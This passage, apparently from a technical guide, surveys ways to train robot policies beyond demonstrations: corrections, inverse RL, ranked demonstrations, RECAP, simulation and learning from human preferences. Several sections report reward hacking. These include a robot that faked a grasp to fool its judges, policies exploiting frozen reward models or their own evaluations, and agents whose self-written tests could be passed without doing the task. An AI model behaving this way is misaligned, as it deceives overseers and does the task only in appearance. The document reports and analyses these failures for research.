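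Teegavarapu and colleagues also found problems with the quality of corrections. Their trained networks scored corrections lower than full human demonstrations, and scored the finished policy's actions at least as highly as the human's in the same situations. The researchers attribute the second result mainly to people and policies solving the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. Whatever the reason, it is risky to treat every correction as the right answer.

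A takeover also requires the same skill as a demonstration. Nobody can take control of a one-legged robot halfway through a backflip and land it. When behaviour is too fast to correct live, a person can sometimes label a slowed-down recording instead, as a pilot could for a fast flight, but they must still know the right action. If a planner can compute that action, it can do the labelling, as in Super Mario.

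Recovery is a partial exception. A person who can't do the task may still be able to put the robot back where it can try again, and the policy can learn to do this itself. However, retries help only if the policy sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds in 5% of tries and always recovers, ten tries give it about a 40% chance of success. If it never succeeds, the missing skill has to come from somewhere other than human demonstrations.

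### Planning the corrections

Operators need a shared rule for when to step in. A sensible rule is to take over when the robot has made no progress for several seconds, or when its next movement could break something or make the task impossible to finish. If operators step in at every odd movement, the team can't see which mistakes the policy can already recover from. It may be too late to correct the robot once it has failed completely. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react in time, so a fast or dangerous robot needs an automatic stop, slower practice runs or people to label the correct actions afterwards.

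For a long task, the operator should usually bring the robot back to a familiar position, complete the stage and end the episode. If operators can't do this reliably in a few trial interventions, the team should improve the controls or give them more practice before recording hundreds.

How much weight the corrections need depends on how much other data there is. HG-DAgger pools them with the demonstrations, and its first 2,000 corrective frames made up a sixth of the data. An hour of corrections at thirty frames a second would add 108,000 frames to Hugging Face's 14.1 million, or less than 1%. A team with a dataset that large may have to sample the corrections more often during training, then check that the policy still does well in ordinary situations.

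A policy that also learns from reward has less need to copy corrections closely. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the imitation term a weight of about 0.1 and add a small bonus for actions taken during interventions, to encourage exploration in that direction. With four people correcting simulated robots, their method did better than HG-DAgger, which they think relied too heavily on imperfect corrections. Amin and colleagues, whose operators were experts, instead mark every correction as a good action. An imitation weight of 0.1 would make little sense in plain cloning, where the corrections are the only information about what to do after a mistake.

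The number of rounds varies widely. The forest drone had three, the racing game needed fifteen for a perfect record, and RaC used six to ten on its real tasks. Amin and colleagues found that one round often brought a large improvement. They start each round from the original pretrained model to help avoid drift.

A team should judge progress by rollouts without human help, because the number of takeovers can fall when operators become more tolerant as well as when the policy improves. The drone got slightly worse in dense forest after its second round but much better after its third, so one bad round isn't a reason to stop. With 60 rollouts and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a small change between rounds may be due to chance.

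The team should stop collecting corrections when two or three rounds in a row bring no clear improvement, or when operators find little to correct. It should then keep the best policy, which may not be the latest. If the remaining failures come from something the cameras can't capture, the robot needs another sensor. If the policy is reliable but slow, or fails where the operators also fail, more corrections are unlikely to help.

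## Learning a better policy than the one demonstrated

Corrections rarely make a policy faster than its operators, and they can't teach it a movement that the operators can't make. To do better than the demonstrator, a policy needs practice and a measure of how well it achieves the goal. That measure can be inferred from the demonstrations, which are treated as evidence of what the expert wanted, or provided by someone who judges the outcome of each attempt.

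### Demonstrations as evidence of a goal

Inverse RL infers a reward from demonstrations, but more than one reward always fits them. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward that is always zero fits any demonstration because every policy then earns the same. This ambiguity causes harm when the demonstrations fit two goals that conflict in a new situation. For instance, ALVINN's driver could have been following the dirt road or keeping the ditch on the right.

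Maximum-entropy inverse RL, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that the expert usually acts well but sometimes makes mistakes. In a task without chance events, the probability that the expert produces an attempt τ depends on its total reward R(τ):

$$P(\tau)\propto e^{R(\tau)}$$

Suppose an operator takes a short route around a box in 75% of demonstrations and a longer route in 25%. The short route is three times as likely, so its reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. RL with this reward would train a policy to take the short route every time, whereas a cloned policy would still take the long route a quarter of the time.

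If an awkward joystick made every operator take the long route, the same calculation would rank the long route higher. Inverse RL can therefore remove occasional mistakes, but it needs extra information to remove a flaw that all the demonstrations share.

### One ideal flight from several flawed ones

*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) describes how a radio-controlled helicopter was taught aerobatics from demonstrations. An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre several times. No flight was perfect, but the flaws differed from one flight to the next.

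The method treats each flight as a noisy copy of a single intended path, with some parts flown too fast and others too slowly. It lines the flights up in time with its current estimate of that path, uses the aligned flights to improve the estimate, and repeats. The path also has to fit an approximate model of the helicopter's physics, so it isn't simply the average of the flights. The team could also add what they knew about a maneuver, such as that a flip should stay in one place. A controller then flew the helicopter along the estimated path.

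The helicopter flew every manoeuvre better than the pilot had in the demonstrations, and it performed the first autonomous loops. If the pilot's errors are independent from flight to flight, the average of nine flights has about a third of the error of a single flight. But averaging doesn't remove a habit the pilot repeats in every flight, and it only works if all the flights attempt the same path.

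### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Ranking demonstrations can show what counts as improvement, even if none of them is good. Brown, Goo and colleagues used this idea in T-REX, presented in 2019. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a network learns to assign rewards so that the better of any two earns the higher total. RL then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. The policy can outperform the best demonstration by doing more of whatever distinguishes the better demonstrations from the worse ones.

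On simulated walking tasks and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. However, extrapolation can go wrong if the ranking correlates with something irrelevant. For example, if the better shirt-folding demonstrations all took place in the afternoon, the network might learn to reward afternoon light.

Li and colleagues, who studied operators limited by their joystick controls, say that T-REX and similar methods recover the best behaviour already present in noisy data. T-REX's scores suggest that such methods can sometimes exceed it. But when the controls limit every demonstration in the same way, ranking the demonstrations gives little information about how to move without that limit. In the team's tests with limited demonstrators, a related method that ranks demonstrations by how much noise it has added to them failed to learn a successful policy.

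### Rewarding progress instead of actions

Li and colleagues' own method assumes that the operator reaches the right goal by an inefficient route. It ignores the operator's actions and trains a network f to estimate how close each state s is to the goal. For step t of a demonstration with T steps, the target is

$$f(s_t)=\delta^{\,T-t}$$

With δ = 0.95, a state 30 steps from the end scores 0.21 and one 10 steps from the end scores 0.60. The reward for each move is the increase in this score. Because RL gives less weight to later rewards, a policy gets more reward by reaching the goal sooner, whatever actions it takes.

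An earlier version of this approach gave states outside the demonstrations a target of zero, so a shortcut through new states looked like lost progress. Li and colleagues fill in the missing scores from the robot's own attempts. They run the network several times with random parts switched off, and treat a state as familiar if the outputs agree closely. If the robot leaves a familiar state 30 steps from the goal and, four steps later, reaches another that is 10 steps from the goal, the method treats the three states in between as 25, 20 and 15 steps from the goal.

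In a simple grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically and needed 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally, so it could finish in as few as 24 steps, and it averaged 25.2. None of the other methods did better than the demonstrator.

For a test on a real arm, people recorded 550 simulated demonstrations of picking up a cube, using a game controller that moved the gripper along one axis at a time. The cloned policy took 100 seconds on the real arm and the new policy took 12, which is about eight times as fast, although the paper rounds this up to ten.

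The task was easy in some respects. The cube started in one of three fixed positions, and the policy received the cube's coordinates instead of camera images. Training used up to about ten million simulated steps, which would take a real arm more than eleven days at ten steps a second. The method also needs a clear goal state, so it wouldn't suit a task such as stirring a sauce.

### How RECAP learns from practice

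Simulators reproduce fabric poorly, and a real robot can make hundreds or thousands of attempts but not millions. RECAP, the method that Amin and colleagues used to train the VLA π\*0.6, works with data on that scale:

1. People demonstrate the task, and the team fine-tunes a pretrained VLA on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. An operator may also take over to correct it.
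3. A second network, the value function, learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. The value function is used to label each action as better or worse than a threshold.
5. The team retrains the policy on everything, with the labels as an extra input, and returns to step 2.

The reward at step t of an attempt that ends at step T is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and it failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

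where C_fail is a large penalty. In an attempt that will succeed, the total reward still to come is minus the number of steps left. The value function V predicts this total from the observation o, and the *advantage* of an action measures whether the next N steps went better than predicted:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

During practice, N is 50, which is one second of robot time. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and a second later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot did in 50 steps what usually takes 100. If the robot crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. (The team rescales these values, which doesn't affect the idea.)

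The value function can also trace a failure to an earlier mistake. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and then can't insert it. Once the value function has learned from similar attempts, it should predict a worse outcome straight after the grasp. The grasp then gets the negative label, even though the failure shows only later.

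Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts is positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they made only about 10% positive, so that only the fastest work got the positive label. The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". At run time, they always give it the positive label.

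### Why the failures stay in the data

RECAP trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones. A failed attempt may contain several good grasps before the mistake, and the policy learns from the negative labels what to avoid when prompted for positive actions. RECAP's labels serve a similar purpose to π0.7's quality labels, but a network assigns them and can rate each moment separately.

Requesting positive actions improves the policy because of Bayes' rule. If π(a) is how often action a appears in the data in a given situation, then

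$$\pi(a\mid\text{positive})=\pi(a)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a)}{P(\text{positive})}$$

Suppose the data contain two grips in equal numbers, and 60% of the first grip's uses are positive but only 20% of the second's. The first grip then makes up 75% of the positive examples, so asking the policy for positive actions raises that grip's share from 50% to 75%. More practice can raise it further.

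A grip that never appears in the data has probability π(a) = 0, and labelling the data cannot change that. Amin and colleagues rely on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to introduce new solutions, an approach to exploration they describe as relatively naive.

### What practice achieved

The table shows how much data the team collected for each task and what changed compared with the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

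| Task | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Diverse laundry | 450 without help and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success below 90% |
| Espresso | 414 without help and 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
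| Box assembly | 600 without help and 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
| One shirt, collar facing up | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

Failures roughly halved on the diverse laundry and espresso tasks. The team measured the diverse laundry result on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The company announced that success at making espresso more than doubled, but the halving of failures reported in the paper implies a much smaller gain, because the final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, which is evidence of reliability outside short tests.

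The collar test shows that practice can remove a specific fault. The team always laid the shirt out in a position that often led the original policy to misfold it, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. The main text says that the policy learned this without human corrections, but an appendix to the first version of the paper lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether practice alone fixed the fault.

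### Other ways to use the same practice data

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two established RL methods on T-shirts and shorts. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) also copies recorded actions, but gives little weight to those with a low advantage. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change.

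AWR and PPO both had much lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on the policy trained from demonstrations. AWR produced a policy that succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on changes to the policy. It also requires the probability of each action under the policy, which is hard to compute for flow-matching models.

The comparison favours RECAP for learning from a fixed set of robot attempts, but it doesn't show that RECAP is better in general. PPO normally collects fresh attempts after every small change, which is easy in simulation but difficult on a robot. The two alternatives also started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so some of the difference may come from RECAP's better starting point.

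In the same experiment, training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's unassisted attempts, gave worse results. The best mix depended on the task.

RECAP still requires people to reset the scene, judge every attempt and provide corrections. For box assembly, the two rounds contained 1,920 attempts, which would take 320 hours of robot time if each lasted the full ten minutes allowed. Each round of retraining then took an average of about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

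### Practising only the hardest part

Training small networks alongside the VLA takes much less compute than retraining the whole model. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) first fine-tunes a VLA on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of a task, and also trains an extra component to compress the model's internal activations into a single short vector, the RL token. The VLA then stays fixed while two small networks learn on the robot.

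One of these networks, the critic, estimates the value Q(x, a) of carrying out a chunk of actions a in situation x, where x combines the RL token with readings such as joint positions. The other, the actor, receives the VLA's proposed chunk ã and produces an edited version. Its training minimises

$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2$$

The first term favours actions that are likely to succeed soon, and the second keeps them close to the VLA's proposal. β sets the balance between the two. Removing the second term reduced performance more than any other change the team tested, because the robot then had to search the full 140-dimensional space of chunks (ten actions of 14 numbers each).

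During training, the VLA did the easy parts of each task and a person decided when to hand control to the small network for the hardest part. The tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. After 400 to 1,000 practice episodes (15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data), the robot did the hardest parts up to three times as fast. In one screw test, success rose from 20% to 65%.

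On the Ethernet task, half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than every teleoperated demonstration. The VLA tended to approach the port, back away and try again. The trained policy pushed the connector in and, if it caught, kept pressing while wiggling it slightly, a behaviour that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In the same comparison, a policy fine-tuned on human interventions succeeded about as often but gained much less speed.

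This is some of the clearest evidence that a robot can do better than its demonstrators at a physical skill. But it applies to one short insertion, and the researchers started those tests with the robot already near the port. Success also improved on full attempts at the screw and zip-tie tasks, but it was lower overall because mistakes in the earlier stages made the last one harder. A person also had to mark each attempt as a success or failure.

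### Choosing among the cloned policy's own suggestions

Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, don't train a new actor at all. The cloned policy stays fixed and suggests 32 or 64 possible action chunks at a time. A separate network Q, trained on both successful and failed attempts, scores them. The robot carries out a weighted average, in which suggestion a gets a weight proportional to

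$$e^{Q(o,a)/\lambda}$$

After each batch of attempts, only the scoring network learns, so failures can inform the robot's choices without the risk that the policy will copy them.

On a real two-armed robot, the team started with 100 demonstrations and ran five rounds of 20 attempts on each task. The success rate rose from 40% to 90% for stacking cups and from 25% to 80% for sliding a card into a wallet. Fine-tuning the policy on its successful attempts alone reached 55% and 30%. The numbers of attempts are small, but gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

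It is less clear how much the scores contribute. Q lies between 0 and 1 and the published setting for λ is 1, so the best suggestion can get at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. The robot therefore executes something close to a plain average, and averaging alone may make its movements steadier. The main comparison has no unweighted average among its five methods, which would have tested this. Averaging also risks steering the robot into the post when some suggestions go left and others go right.

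Giridhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn a behaviour that the cloned policy almost never produces. The original demonstrations must lead to at least an occasional success, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to score highly.

### Turning specialists back into one model

RECAP produces a separate specialist model for each task. Ai and colleagues trained a single model, π0.7, on data that included the specialists' practice attempts, each labelled with its speed and quality. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates on both laundry tasks, espresso making and box building, sometimes with higher throughput.

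π0.7 learned these skills by imitation, but part of what it imitated was the work of programs that had practised. Practice can therefore raise the quality of the demonstrations available to a later model. A team still has to do the practice for each new skill, and the result doesn't show that π0.7 could have reached the same level from human recordings alone.

Robots that could choose and evaluate their own practice would need less human work. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) presents FIND, a system that uses the objects in front of the robot to choose a task that is possible there but that the robot hasn't mastered. After each attempt, FIND evaluates the outcome and uses it to update both the policy and the choice of future tasks. Each task starts from the scene the previous one left, so a person has to reset the scene less often. Across eight real tasks, success rose from 55% to 71.9%.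 Human assessors judged success independently of the system's own evaluations, which matters because a policy trained on those evaluations could learn to exploit their errors.

### Practice in simulation

A simulator can reset itself, measure success exactly and run many copies of a robot at once. With 4,000 copies running at normal speed, one day provides about eleven years of practice. NVIDIA, which develops simulation software for robots, argues that training some robots in the real world would be too slow, expensive and risky. This argument is strongest for walking, where robots fall constantly early in training and a simulator can measure speed and balance directly.

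A policy trained in simulation may not transfer to a real robot, because it may exploit errors in the simulator, such as a floor with too much grip. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies friction, weight, motor strength and delay during training so that the policy has to work across the whole range. A wide range makes transfer more likely but can also make the policy cautious, since it must handle the most slippery floor as well as the real one. Randomisation also can't supply physics that the simulator lacks, such as exactly how a particular fabric folds.

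Transfer is easier when the policy doesn't depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. In the cube experiment by Li and colleagues, the policy received positions instead of images. Another approach is to train a language model to write programs that call ready-made robot functions. According to The Decoder, RL in simulation raised one small model's success at stacking cubes from 4% to 44%, and the same model succeeded in 76% of attempts on a real arm without further training. The model doesn't work directly from camera images, so differences in appearance hardly affect it. The higher real-world figure probably reflects different test conditions. The ready-made functions also handled much of the task, and someone had to build them first.

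### Tracking motion from human video

Writing a reward for a graceful cartwheel is hard, but videos of cartwheels are plentiful. In *SFV*, published in 2018, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues taught simulated characters acrobatic skills from online video clips. The process has three parts. A vision model estimates the person's pose in each frame, an optimisation step smooths these poses into a plausible motion, and RL trains a policy to reproduce the motion under simulated physics. A typical tracking reward has the form

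$$r_t=\exp\!\big(-k\,\|q_t-\hat q_t\|^2\big)$$

where q_t is the character's pose, q̂_t is the pose in the reference motion and k sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match earns 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the poses diverge.

The video contains no motor commands, so behavioural cloning can't use it directly. RL is used to find the forces that produce the motion. A video of a gymnast's backflip could therefore help to train a humanoid robot to do one, even though nobody could teleoperate the robot through it. The robot still imitates a person, but that person no longer has to operate its controls. This doesn't help with the one-legged robot, which has no human motion to follow.

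Moving from a simulated character to a real humanoid brings back the transfer problem. *ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with some real-world data. The team trained policies in simulation to track human motions adapted to the Unitree G1 robot's proportions. They then ran the policies on the real robot, recorded where its movements differed from the simulator's, and trained a network to correct the simulator. Training the policies further in the corrected simulator reduced the tracking error more than randomisation did.

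Tracking works best when the body's motion is the task, as in dancing or jumping. When a hand must turn a key, video shows roughly where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed, and a small error in the estimated finger positions can make the hand miss the key. A policy could match the video closely and earn a high reward without unlocking the door, so the reward also has to measure what happened to the object.

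### Coding agents that set up the training

Setting up a simulation and writing its reward take expert time, and language models can now do part of that work. In *Eureka*, published in 2023, Ma and colleagues had a language model write rewards as code and revise them based on how policies trained with them performed in simulation. The model's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. With training in stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen, a skill that would be very hard to demonstrate by teleoperation. This was only in simulation, so it doesn't show that a real hand could do the same.

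Agents can also run the experiments on real robots. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, coding agents choose among training methods, including cloning and RL, test the resulting policies and revise their approach. The Decoder reports that eight agents took about two hours to master pushing a T-shaped block, compared with about five hours for one agent. On a pin-insertion task, the agents reached 100% success faster than a comparable method that involved a person.

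NVIDIA reports a 99% "pass@8" success rate across the tasks it shows. This measure usually counts a task as solved if at least one of eight tries succeeds. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded 44% of the time would reach 99%. A 44% success rate may be enough for a robot that can safely try again, but not for one that handles glass. The 99% figure also isn't directly comparable with success rates for single attempts, such as those for RECAP.

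Agents reduce the engineering work but still need a reliable test of success. Cameras or sensors can check the outcomes of the block and pin tasks. But an agent that writes its own test for a neatly folded shirt could produce a policy that passes the test and leaves the shirt creased. According to The Decoder, the real world also remains much harder for these agents than simulation.

### Why most robots still start from demonstrations

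A policy can learn from practice only if some attempts turn out better than others. A policy with a 40% success rate will succeed about eight times in a batch of 20 attempts, but one with a 0.1% success rate needs about 1,000 attempts for a single success, which may be acceptable in simulation but not on a real robot. Demonstrations are often the easiest way to reach a success rate high enough for practice to be useful.

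Demonstrations remain common even for robots that also use simulation. To train its Atlas humanoid for long manipulation tasks, Boston Dynamics begins with teleoperated demonstrations, some recorded in simulation. RECAP's pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, so the 600 to 1,920 practice attempts per task are a small part of its total data.

If a cloned policy succeeds fairly often but works slowly, a team should consider letting it practise before recording more demonstrations, provided that failures have minor consequences and someone can judge the outcome. The team can begin with the stage that fails most, as Xu and colleagues did, and compare the result with the simpler method of fine-tuning on successful attempts. If the policy never succeeds at a stage, demonstrating or correcting that stage addresses the problem more directly.

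Simulation is the natural starting point for a behaviour nobody can demonstrate, provided the simulator reproduces the relevant physics and a program can measure success. A team should test an early policy on the real robot before spending weeks on simulated practice, because a high simulated score may reflect an error in the simulator. If a suitable human motion exists, training the robot to track it can replace much of the reward design. If there is no human motion to copy and no obvious formula for success, as with the one-legged backflip, the reward may have to come from people comparing attempts.

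## Teaching by comparison when people can only recognise the behaviour

When nobody can demonstrate a behaviour or write a formula for it, people may still be able to tell which of two attempts came closer to it. Researchers can use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, and then use RL to look for a policy that scores highly. Christiano and colleagues were the first to show that this works on complex tasks with deep neural networks, and researchers have since trained chatbots in a similar way.

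### How the 2017 method works

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and RL adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's attempts. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" ones, and its new scores go back to the first process.

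RL needs a reward at every step, far more often than a person could supply one. In these experiments, the reward model scored all of the policy's behaviour, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

The team trained three reward models on different random samples of people's answers. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which answers would be useful, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

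### Turning choices into rewards

Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards that the model gives two clips, each summed over all the frames. The method assumes that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the probability that a person chooses clip 1 is about 73%. People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the better one is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. Half of those favour clip 1, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05, or about 71%.

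The adjustment matters most when the clips are very different. If their totals were 20 and 0 and the person pressed the wrong key, the log loss for that answer would be 20 without the adjustment and 3 with it, so a few mistakes can't dominate the training.

The reward model is trained to assign the highest possible probability to the answers people gave. People don't identify which moment made a clip better, but if frames of an upright robot often appear in the preferred clips, the model learns to give those frames more reward. Its predictions depend only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same amount to every frame's reward wouldn't change them. The team therefore rescales the rewards to a standard range before using them for RL.

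### What the comparisons achieved

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, which the learner never saw. With 700 human comparisons per task, the learner did nearly as well as one trained by RL on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as comparisons computed from the true reward to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged robot, for which human comparisons were more useful, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

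These tasks are a weak test of recognition, because the judges followed written rules. For the one-legged robot, for example, they had to favour movement to the right and use height only to break ties. The human results also come from a single run per task, and on two tasks one of the researchers did the judging.

Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Policies trained on answers computed from the game's score matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Policies trained on human answers usually did about as well as these or slightly worse, but on Enduro, a racing game, they did better than RL with the game's own score. Random driving in Enduro seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives RL little to learn from, whereas the human judges favoured any progress towards overtaking.

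No reward function existed for the one-legged robot's backflip. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour in total, or about four seconds each. The simulated runner HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip also required about 70 hours of simulated practice. A real robot would probably not survive that many failed flips, so teaching the flip with an hour of human feedback was practical only because the practice took place in a simulator. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a backflip they found much less elegant. Comparison therefore took less of their time and gave a result they preferred,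 but it wasn't the only way to train the skill.

### Why people have to keep answering

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the method often failed. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the same rally could repeat endlessly. The early clips show only clumsy play, so the reward model also faces distribution shift when a better policy reaches situations that the comparisons didn't cover.

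Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether a finished reward model would be safer. They stopped updating reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three of nine games, the policies found behaviour that the model scored highly but made the real score fall sharply. When comparisons continued during training, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips and received poor ratings, and they saw no lasting exploitation.

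A team that collects comparisons once and reuses the reward model for a new policy loses this protection. The team should at least have people compare clips from the new policy before trusting a rising score from the reward model.

### What a judge has to be able to see

People comparing video clips can judge only what the clips show. The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed it because viewers can't see forces in a video. If forces matter on a real robot, designers could display them as a graph in the clip or add a penalty for measured force to the learned reward.

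Short clips can also leave out context. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were hard to follow. People had to play each game for five minutes before judging it, and they needed to recognise good play even if they couldn't play well themselves.

Comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, two clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same answer as two with rewards of 10 and 100. In the submarine game Seaquest, this limitation made it hard to learn that rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface is worth much more than shooting enemies.

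The two options must also look different. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that wants to know how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking about 24.9 and 25.1 would divide the range neatly in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. Their method chooses the question with the highest expected information,

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

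where w stands for the person's true preferences and H is uncertainty in bits. For 24.9 against 25.1, the answer is a coin toss even if w is known, so both terms are 1 bit and the question is worth nothing. For 22 against 28, the answer is uncertain beforehand but nearly certain once w is known, so the question is worth almost a full bit. The method stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than the cost of answering it.

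### What the policy has to find by itself

Comparisons can guide a policy before its first success. If a robot has never completed a backflip, every attempt gets the same failure label, but a judge can still prefer a hop that rotates slightly further. However, the policy has to produce such differences by chance. If every clip shows the robot twitching on the floor, the judge can only call a tie or guess.

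Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare, or in the detective game Private Eye. In most pairs, neither clip contained any points, so there was little basis for preferring one. More comparisons of such clips wouldn't have helped, because the learner first needed to reach parts of the game worth judging.

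### Judges who are fooled

OpenAI reports that one simulated robot, trained to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead. From the camera's angle this looked like a grasp, so the judges approved it. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

More comparisons would not have fixed the false grasp, because the judges would have kept approving it. New comparisons can correct an exploited reward model because it gives a high score to behaviour that people would reject. When the judges are mistaken, they need better evidence, such as a second camera or a test that lifts and shakes the object.

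A judge can also see the whole behaviour and still reward the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy could sometimes gain by missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues found that training on human answers worked clearly worse than training on computed ones in these three games.

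Occasional mistakes by judges are less serious. People gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which made little difference in most games but substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. A team can measure its judges' error rate by including pairs whose answer it already knows. If judges often get these wrong, longer clips or a better camera angle will probably help more than collecting more comparisons.

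### Adding a demonstration

A demonstration can lead the learner to the region worth judging, even if it is clumsy. Palan and colleagues, whose Fetch robot study compared the two kinds of teaching, call their combined method DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal and height above the table, and tries to find the weights:

1. A person gives at least one demonstration. The program assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, favouring those under which the demonstration earns a high reward.
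2. The program generates two movements whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.
3. The person picks one, the program updates the probabilities, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Suppose the person cares most about either staying low or avoiding the block, and the demonstration puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of staying low. The person then picks a movement that somebody who cares most about staying low would choose 80% of the time, and somebody who cares most about avoiding the block would choose 30% of the time. The odds become 1.6 to 0.3, so the probability that the person cares most about staying low rises from 67% to 84%.

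In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions estimated the weights about as well as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. Adding two more demonstrations slowed learning on the arm-reaching task, where good demonstrations were harder to produce. The program can also keep the demonstration as a third option in each question and replace it whenever the person prefers another option. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

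Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is more efficient, because the program can then choose questions about what remains uncertain. Comparisons can also correct a demonstration that was skilful but didn't show the behaviour the person wanted. Palan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves.

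Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons without choosing features in advance. They first trained the policy to imitate a game tester's recordings, then improved it by RL on a reward model trained from comparisons. A program with access to the game score made most of the comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, and made progress possible in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

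The paper reports that the policy outperformed people on Pong and Enduro, but the human standard was not high. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In Enduro, the demonstrations held the learner back because they kept pulling it towards play worse than its own.

A program can also turn demonstrations into comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues automatically marked clips of the tester's play as better than clips of the early policy's. This helped in games that were hard to explore but hurt performance in Breakout, because the tester never used the winning trick of sending the ball behind the wall. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies a similar idea to real robot arms. Mehta and Losey train the reward model to score each demonstration or correction above slightly altered copies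 of itself, so that all three kinds of feedback become comparisons. If the person's movement was clumsy, though, some of the altered copies may be better than the original.

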